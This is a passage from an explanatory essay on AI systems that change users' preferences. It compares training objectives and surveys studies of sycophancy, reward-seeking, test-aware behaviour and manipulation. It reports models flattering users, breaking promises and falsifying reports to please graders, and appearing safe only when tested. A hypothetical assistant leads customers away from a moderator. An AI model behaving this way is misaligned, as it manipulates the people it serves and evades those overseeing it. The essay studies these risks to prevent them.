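If θ* is the outlook of a student who already enjoys statistics, every project scores 10, so Maya's tutor assigns projects from the first lesson.

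A more ambitious choice is idealised preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The philosopher Roderick Firth had earlier suggested judging things as a fully informed, impartial observer would. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could obtain such preferences. Nobody can put Tom in an ideal state of mind and question him. Inferring his ideal preferences from his actual answers would require a correct model of all his biases, so in practice a designer would have to guess.

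Even a sincere choice of θ* can do harm. If θ* is the ambition that Derek, the reluctant poet, had at the start, the objective is the initial-reward objective again and makes him miserable. A designer could choose well for each case, using natural Bob's preferences and energised Diana's. But a general assistant affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and no designer can choose a standard for every such change in advance.

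### Asking every version of the person

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, avoids choosing one version of the person. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when version θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

A version is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. Of the policies that pass, ParetoUD accepts only the Pareto-efficient ones. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other passing policy is at least as good for every version and better for at least one.

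The paper's example of permitted influence is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| What the assistant does | Undecided Taylor | Taylor the cook | Taylor the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages cooking | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Encourages teaching | 10 | 5 | 10 |

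Every version prefers either career to staying stuck, so encouraging either one is acceptable and inaction no longer is. ParetoUD does not determine which career to encourage. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find a similar gap in the test of whether people are better off by their own judgement, because after a life-changing choice they might have been happy either way.

Only inaction passes the condition for Bob. Natural Bob scores each conspiracy theory as a loss of 100, where he would otherwise gain 10. Influenced Bob would gain 200 from it, but the condition applies to each version separately, without adding their scores, so an action fails if any version objects, however much the others would benefit. Keeping the scores separate avoids assuming that a point is worth the same to both Bobs, but it also stops Diana's trainer from nudging her, because tired Diana gives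 a nudge the same score that natural Bob gives a conspiracy theory.

The condition compares inaction only with itself, so nobody can reject it. Inaction passes even though influenced Bob scores it at −100 per step.

A version of a person who never comes to exist can also block a policy. Suppose Maya's tutor could mock her until she despised studying. The tutor doesn't intend to do this, but because it could, the preferences of that possible Maya still count, and she would rather be left alone than have any lesson.

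If only the uninterested and interested Mayas are reachable, the result depends on what counts as inaction. Suppose that without the tutor she would use a textbook, which both versions score at 4 points a lesson, or 40 in total. A course with k projects and 10 − k drills earns 50 − 2k by the uninterested version's scores and 50 + 5k by the interested version's. The uninterested version accepts up to five projects, so the tutor may awaken her interest. But it may also set ten drills, since each extra project raises one version's score and lowers the other's.

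The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a related test for nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that steer people without removing options. A nudge may itself cause people to approve of it afterwards, so Pettigrew also requires approval beforehand. Carroll and colleagues say their condition generalises this test to whole policies.

Pettigrew's test can be less strict, because each version gives an overall judgement that may take other versions into account. If tired Diana gave her energised self more than about 35% of the weight, she would accept the nudge. Natural Bob could refuse to give influenced Bob any weight. The test would then allow the nudge to Diana and rule out the influence on Bob, although the two cases have identical scores. But Carroll and colleagues doubt that such weights can be cleanly separated from a person's present preferences. Natural Bob's −100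 may already reflect what he thinks of becoming a conspiracy theorist.

*Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which makes the objective trivial. Taylor's case shows that this is overstated, because inaction always meets the first condition but can fail the second. The practical worry remains, since a real person's possible selves seldom all agree.

ParetoUD can also permit harm. In Charlie's case, it selects the policy of frightening him into drinking more, because every version of Charlie wants him to drink more than one unit and none of them assigns a score to the change from calm to anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

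### The eight objectives compared

| Objective | What it blocks | What good it also blocks | What harm it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Influence that lowers a person's later scores by more than it gains | Growth that makes people harder to please | Converting Bob |
| Final reward | Influence that people come to resent | Help that the final self does not value | Converting Bob, even in one step |
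| Initial reward | Gains from making people easier to please | Maya's interest and Tom's recovery | Preference lock-in, and Derek's misery |
| Natural-shifts reward | The same gains, and some lock-in | Improvement beyond natural development | Derek's misery, and clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Every departure from natural change | All three helpful cases | Bad changes that would have happened anyway |
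| Myopic reward | Influence that pays off only later | Slow learning and therapy | Clickbait, and keeping Bob influenced |
| Privileged reward | Whatever scores badly by the chosen standard | Changes that the standard undervalues | Mistakes in the standard, and side effects such as Derek's misery |
| ParetoUD | Anything that one version rates below inaction | Diana's nudges | Frightening Charlie |

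Carroll and colleagues judged each objective's best policies in five examples (Bob, Derek, the clickbait user, Diana and Charlie). Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD were the only objectives that never led to a policy they considered undesirable. The best policy under the constrained objective was inaction in all five examples, counting news as the recommender's default, and under ParetoUD it was inaction in four. Cautious objectives do well on these examples because most of them feature influence that a designer would want to stop. These two objectives would look worse on a set with more students like Maya.

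### Whether declining to choose is neutral

Farquhar and colleagues call it an "unenviable task" to write down which preferences are desirable. They would rather give a system no incentive to shape preferences than an incentive to encourage the "right" ones. On this view, Maya's missed interest is a loss that comes with the safeguard.

Sharma and colleagues also oppose training assistants to hold predetermined "good" values. Drawing on Carl Rogers's approach to psychotherapy, they argue that people must discover their values for themselves. But they do not consider every change harmful. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Correcting this person's false belief that the land is degraded scrub would help them judge, whereas pressing them to put economic needs above the environment could replace their judgement with the assistant's.

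By that standard, Omar's adviser is helping him, and so is Maya's tutor if her curiosity is her own response to the subject. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly separates legitimate changes, which AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires understanding what caused the change. None of the eight objectives distinguishes changes by cause in this way. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists how to distinguish genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

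*Constructive Alignment* calls influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable". Schools, for example, deliberately cultivate fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns treat the desire to smoke as partly a product of addiction and misinformation. The paper also cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work or how readily they speak up for themselves. An AI system that simply satisfies such preferences helps preserve them.

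Even measuring preferences can influence them. People favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. A designer who asks Maya for her initial preferences may therefore affect her answer by how the question is worded.

Ballot papers raise the same difficulty. Open for Debate's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021) explains that voters without a strong preference tend to choose the first name on the list. Somebody's name has to come first. Officials can randomise the order so that no candidate gains systematically, but each voter still sees a particular name at the top. Similarly, removing an AI's incentive to influence people stops systematic steering but doesn't make the system's effects neutral.

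*Constructive Alignment* is right that no design is neutral, but restraint is still justified if letting a company rank preferences would do more harm than losing the benefits of helpful influence. As with the choice of baseline, that is more plausible for a video feed than for a tutor, whose students came to learn.

The paper's alternative includes two constraints on how a person may change. One limits inner conflict:

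Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε,

where D measures how far the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values recommend different actions, γ reduces the weight of later conflict, and ε is the limit. The other limits how much the person regrets what happened, judged by their final preferences. A contented, converted Bob could satisfy both, so the proposal would have to rely on its caps on influence to protect him. Tom might break the first constraint, because therapy sets his wish to hide against his wish for company. If γ is below 1, the early sessions, when that conflict may be worst, count the most.

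### Agreeing to a goal in advance

A person can also choose the change themselves. Suppose Maya asks her tutor at the start to get her interested in statistics, and she gives 20 points to ending the course interested. One project and nine drills now earn 48 + 20 = 68 points by her initial preferences, compared with 50 for drills alone. The tutor therefore scores higher by awakening her interest, and no designer has to decide that the interest is worth having.

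Her agreement covers the goal but not the means. The tutor could also get her to study by frightening her about unemployment, so she would need to know and accept its methods. Tom can't ask for wishes he does not yet have, but he could agree to a course of treatment he is free to stop.

That freedom matters because Derek would gladly have agreed to become a poet, and a binding agreement would hold him to a life he came to hate. But Alice's ban on unhealthy food gives her little protection if she can cancel it at any moment. She could instead agree to a waiting period and to confirm any cancellation with someone other than the assistant. This would protect her from a passing craving or a single persuasive conversation, but not from an assistant that had gradually and permanently changed her mind.

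## Whether trained systems stop manipulating when the incentive is removed

Alice's assistant may still flatter her even if its training objective gives it nothing to gain by doing so. The proofs about the objectives above describe the policies that would earn the most reward, but training may produce a policy that falls short of that optimum or scores well for reasons the designer didn't foresee. Everitt and colleagues therefore limit their claims about reward tampering to the objective itself.

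### Removing a gain does not add a loss

Suppose a developer has trained the assistant on Alice's ratings, and it now flatters her in 20% of its replies. The developer then switches to an objective under which flattery earns nothing extra. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how common such a trait becomes. Let s be 1 for a reply that flatters and 0 for one that doesn't, let T be the average of s, and let ω be a reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

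ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. (A second term covers traits that researchers measure inside the model, where the score of a given reply can itself change.)

Under the old objective, one step of training might multiply the probability of flattering replies by 1.2 and that of other replies by 0.95. The share of flattery then rises from 20% to 24%, and the covariance between flattery and the multiplier is 0.04. Under the new objective, both kinds of reply earn the same reward on average. If training then treats them alike, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 20%. Flattery declines only if flattering replies earn less than others, perhaps because they contain less useful advice. A penalty on manipulation directly makes them earn less, but a path-specific objective may not.

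A model can also learn a trait that training doesn't directly reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were right varied between training runs, from 10% to 90%. On 512 test questions, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion.

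Agreement may have been a useful shortcut here, since a model that is bad at arithmetic can score well by copying a suggestion that is usually right. The reward function had no term for agreement, so a designer who checked only its terms would have missed this shortcut.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more detailed framework for the same problem. Their Trait Selection Decomposition measures which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and they tested it on several training pipelines and models. They aim to identify the pressure behind an unwanted trait so that a developer can remove that pressure, not just the trait.

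### Where the remaining manipulation comes from

Language models learn from many examples of human persuasion during pretraining, before they receive any rewards. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can select among strategies from the pretraining data and apply different ones to different problems. An assistant might therefore keep a salesman's manner for shopping questions while answering medical ones plainly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes how a model pretrained on many accounts of misbehaving AI systems may be more likely to misbehave when it acts as an AI assistant.

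Habits can also survive from earlier stages of training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four test environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in test-like situations or altering an exposed score. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. Sometimes a model's ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved while a shortcut became more common, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the problem. If Alice's assistant has already learned from user feedback to manipulate, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did, a better objective in the final stage may not undo it.

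Another problem is that a system can learn a goal that only coincided with the objective during training. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Bob's recommender could make the same kind of mistake if it trained on simulated users whose tastes never change, with rewards from a frozen model of those tastes. During training, "show people what they originally liked" and "get people to click" would lead to the same recommendations. Real tastes do change, and a recommender that had learned the second goal could start converting Bob, even though its training objective never rewarded conversion.

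Deployment can also introduce a new goal. A company might take a model whose training gave it no reason to manipulate anyone and give it a strong objective in the prompt, such as keeping customers from cancelling. Even a system that has learned exactly the intended goal could have side effects, since preferences may not be stable.

### When training misses the incentive

The opposite mismatch occurs when an objective rewards manipulation but the model never produces it during training. Soubki and colleagues point out that a trait cannot spread if no output displays it, however strongly it would correlate with reward. Suppose that converting someone takes a careful sequence of five messages, which the model produces by chance in one conversation in a million. Over 100,000 training conversations, it has only about a 10% chance of producing the sequence at all. The trained model may look harmless,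 but the incentive remains, and a longer training run or a more capable model could still lead to manipulation.

A developer who fixes an objective and then sees no manipulation can't assume the fix worked, because the old objective might not have led to manipulation either.

### The same reward with different learning rules

An agent's behaviour depends on its learning algorithm, even when training runs for as long as it needs. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed agents whose chosen action sometimes differs from the one carried out, for example because a supervisor steps in. They found that some common algorithms ignore the interventions completely, while others try to varying degrees to avoid interventions that reduce reward.

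In a hypothetical case, an assistant earns 10 points for each sales pitch it delivers. In the company's own chat, a moderator replaces half of all pitches with a neutral message that earns nothing. The assistant can spend 2 points on persuading the customer to move to an unmonitored chat, where every pitch goes through.

| Learning rule | Value of staying | Value of moving | What the assistant learns |
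|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 8 | To stay |
| Sarsa, using the messages actually sent | 5 | 8 | To move |
| Keeping whichever whole policy earns most | 5 | 8 | To move |

Q-learning values a situation by the best action available in it, as though that action would go through, so it does not account for the moderator when it compares the two chats. Sarsa values a situation by the action that actually follows, so half its pitches in the monitored chat count as zero. Selecting whole policies by their total reward also accounts for the moderator.

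All three learners have the same rewards and causal diagram, and the path test gives the same result for each, but only two learn to lead the customer away from the moderator. The Q-learner's indifference to the intervention is useful when the intervention is a safeguard, but it is a fault when the agent should plan around the change, for example when one of its own actions would damage the agent.

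### Models that learn to please the grader

A trained model might also pursue reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically.

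To test whether models follow the grader or users, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about each. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies shows whom the model follows. Including users' conflicting preference matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably infer that users share it.

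The researchers first tried this method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI had used to improve o3's capabilities, without safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, though the growth was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. The balance between the other authorities changed much less.

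In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
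|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, and a second task, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one. A model like this might well stop manipulating people when developers remove the reward for it, provided the model recognizes the change, but it might start again wherever it came to believe that a grader rewarded results. This is an inference from broken promises in coding tasks, since the experiment did not test whether the models would try to change anyone's preferences.

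The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. It differs from o3 in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered.

### Habits or reward-seeking

Some researchers have long argued that reward shapes a system's habits without becoming its goal. Højmark and colleagues cite Alex Turner's 2022 version of this argument and accept that a model can reliably take high-reward actions without representing reward at all. The agent that ran to the right, for example, did not need to represent how anyone scored it. If this is the usual outcome, removing an incentive prevents training from building new manipulative habits, and the main worry is the habits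 a model already has.

The opposing argument is that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Apollo Research's framework predicts this for a fixed amount of computation. Suppose a run has 10,000 episodes. If they all take place in one environment, training can reinforce a habit that works only there up to 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each such habit can be reinforced at most 10 times, while working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced in all 10,000 episodes. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate, however unlikely it is at the start.

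The toy calculation leaves out other general habits, such as giving accurate answers, which also earns reward in many environments if the graders are good. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It also mentions inoculation prompting, which can help an intended motivation compete. Developers tell the model during training that some unwanted behaviour is acceptable, so that training reinforces following instructions instead of a drive for reward. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that this might reinforce reward-seeking anyway and merely tie it to particular environments.

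The o3 results are strong evidence that a model can come to aim at reward, and the Olmo result is evidence that this is not inevitable. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model could rely on simple habits of pleasing people in ordinary chat and reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. If so, an objective without an incentive to manipulate would need different tests in the two settings.

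### How manipulation responds to incentives after training

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) measured how six trained models respond to stronger or weaker incentives to manipulate. The experiments covered 13,590 scenarios in six environments and varied the instructions, the incentive and how much success depended on manipulation.

In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each says the tokens are worth to it. If both value them at 50, an agent that claims 150 gets 75 tokens instead of 50. The experimenters subtracted a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for overstating. At 250, which is more than an agent could gain by lying, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, lied about as often as before. The experiment changed the payoffs and not the models' training, so it does not show how models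 trained on a different objective would behave.

In four of the environments, the incentive was only a sentence in the prompt that restated or emphasised a goal the agent already had. The average standardised response to these sentences ranged from 0.010 to 0.079, compared with 0.250 for the bargaining penalty and 0.181 for a committee task in which the agent could win or lose. Zaman and colleagues conclude that verbal incentives are inert unless something in the task or the reward backs them up.

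The results differed from the averages in one environment, where the model sorted a manager's email under a hidden instruction that discouraged it from passing on messages about a certain topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded to the verbal incentive about as strongly as to the instructions on whether manipulation was allowed (0.203 against 0.210 for Gemini, and 0.187 against 0.166 for Grok). The other four models hardly responded to the incentive.

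Instructions at deployment had large effects in the same task. The score was the share of messages on the discouraged topic that the model failed to pass on, minus the same share for other messages. Llama's score averaged 0.72 when the prompt permitted manipulation and was still 0.20 when the prompt prohibited it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero in nearly every condition. Depending on the model, a company that removes an incentive in training could therefore undo much of the benefit by deploying the model with a prompt that permits manipulation.

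Good behaviour in one setting also doesn't predict good behaviour in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each environment, and the average correlation between the rankings in the first five environments was 0.055, which is close to zero. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling a product. Each correlation is uncertain because there were only six models, but a developer would be unwise to rely on a single test.

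These environments had no human targets. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. A control group read information cards that favoured one side. Participants rated their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, then chose whether to act on their views, including with money.

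The studies measured how often the model used manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. The model could manipulate when told to, and it did change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed them. A developer who removed an incentive and saw fewer such tactics therefore could not conclude that the model influenced people less. A smaller change in beliefs or behaviour would not prove that manipulation had declined either, because that measure also includes the effects of honest persuasion.

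### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares models that differ only in whether their training objective rewarded manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues did compare recommenders trained with and without an incentive to change tastes, and *MONA* compared its method with ordinary reinforcement learning. But both tested their systems in the training environments, where it would go unnoticed if a system had learned a different goal that happened to produce the intended behavior.

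A stronger test would start with several copies of one model. Some would train on an objective that rewards influencing users, such as the users' own ratings after a conversation. The others would train on the same conversations for the same number of steps, but with the incentive removed, for example by taking the ratings from people the model had not influenced. The experimenters would repeat each run several times, because chance affects which behaviours a model learns. They would then test all the models, including an unmodified copy of the original, on new topics, with new users and under different instructions.

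The original model is needed to interpret the results, as these invented rates of manipulation show:

| Original model | Trained with the incentive | Trained without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 5% | Removing the incentive prevented new manipulation but left the old habits |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | The new objective also reduced the old habits |
| 5% | 20% | 18% | Something other than the incentive spread the manipulation |
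| 5% | 5% | 5% | Training never found the incentive, so the test says nothing about removing it |

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used a partly similar design. To see whether good behaviour carries over to new areas, they used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and compared them with a baseline given the same amount of computation. This tests the effect of rewarding good traits. Removing a reward for bad traits could work less well, because it may leave existing habits in place.

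The tests would also have to account for models that recognise when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues found models that sided with users because they believed they were being tested and thought graders would reward that choice. Experimenters could apply the contrastive method by teaching some copies of a model that graders reward influence over users and others that graders penalise it. If the model trained without the incentive behaved well only when taught that graders penalise influence, its good behaviour would depend on what it believed about its grader.

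The experimenters would also need to recruit or simulate a larger share of vulnerable users than a random sample contains, and report the results for those users separately, because an overall rate can hide harm to a small vulnerable group.
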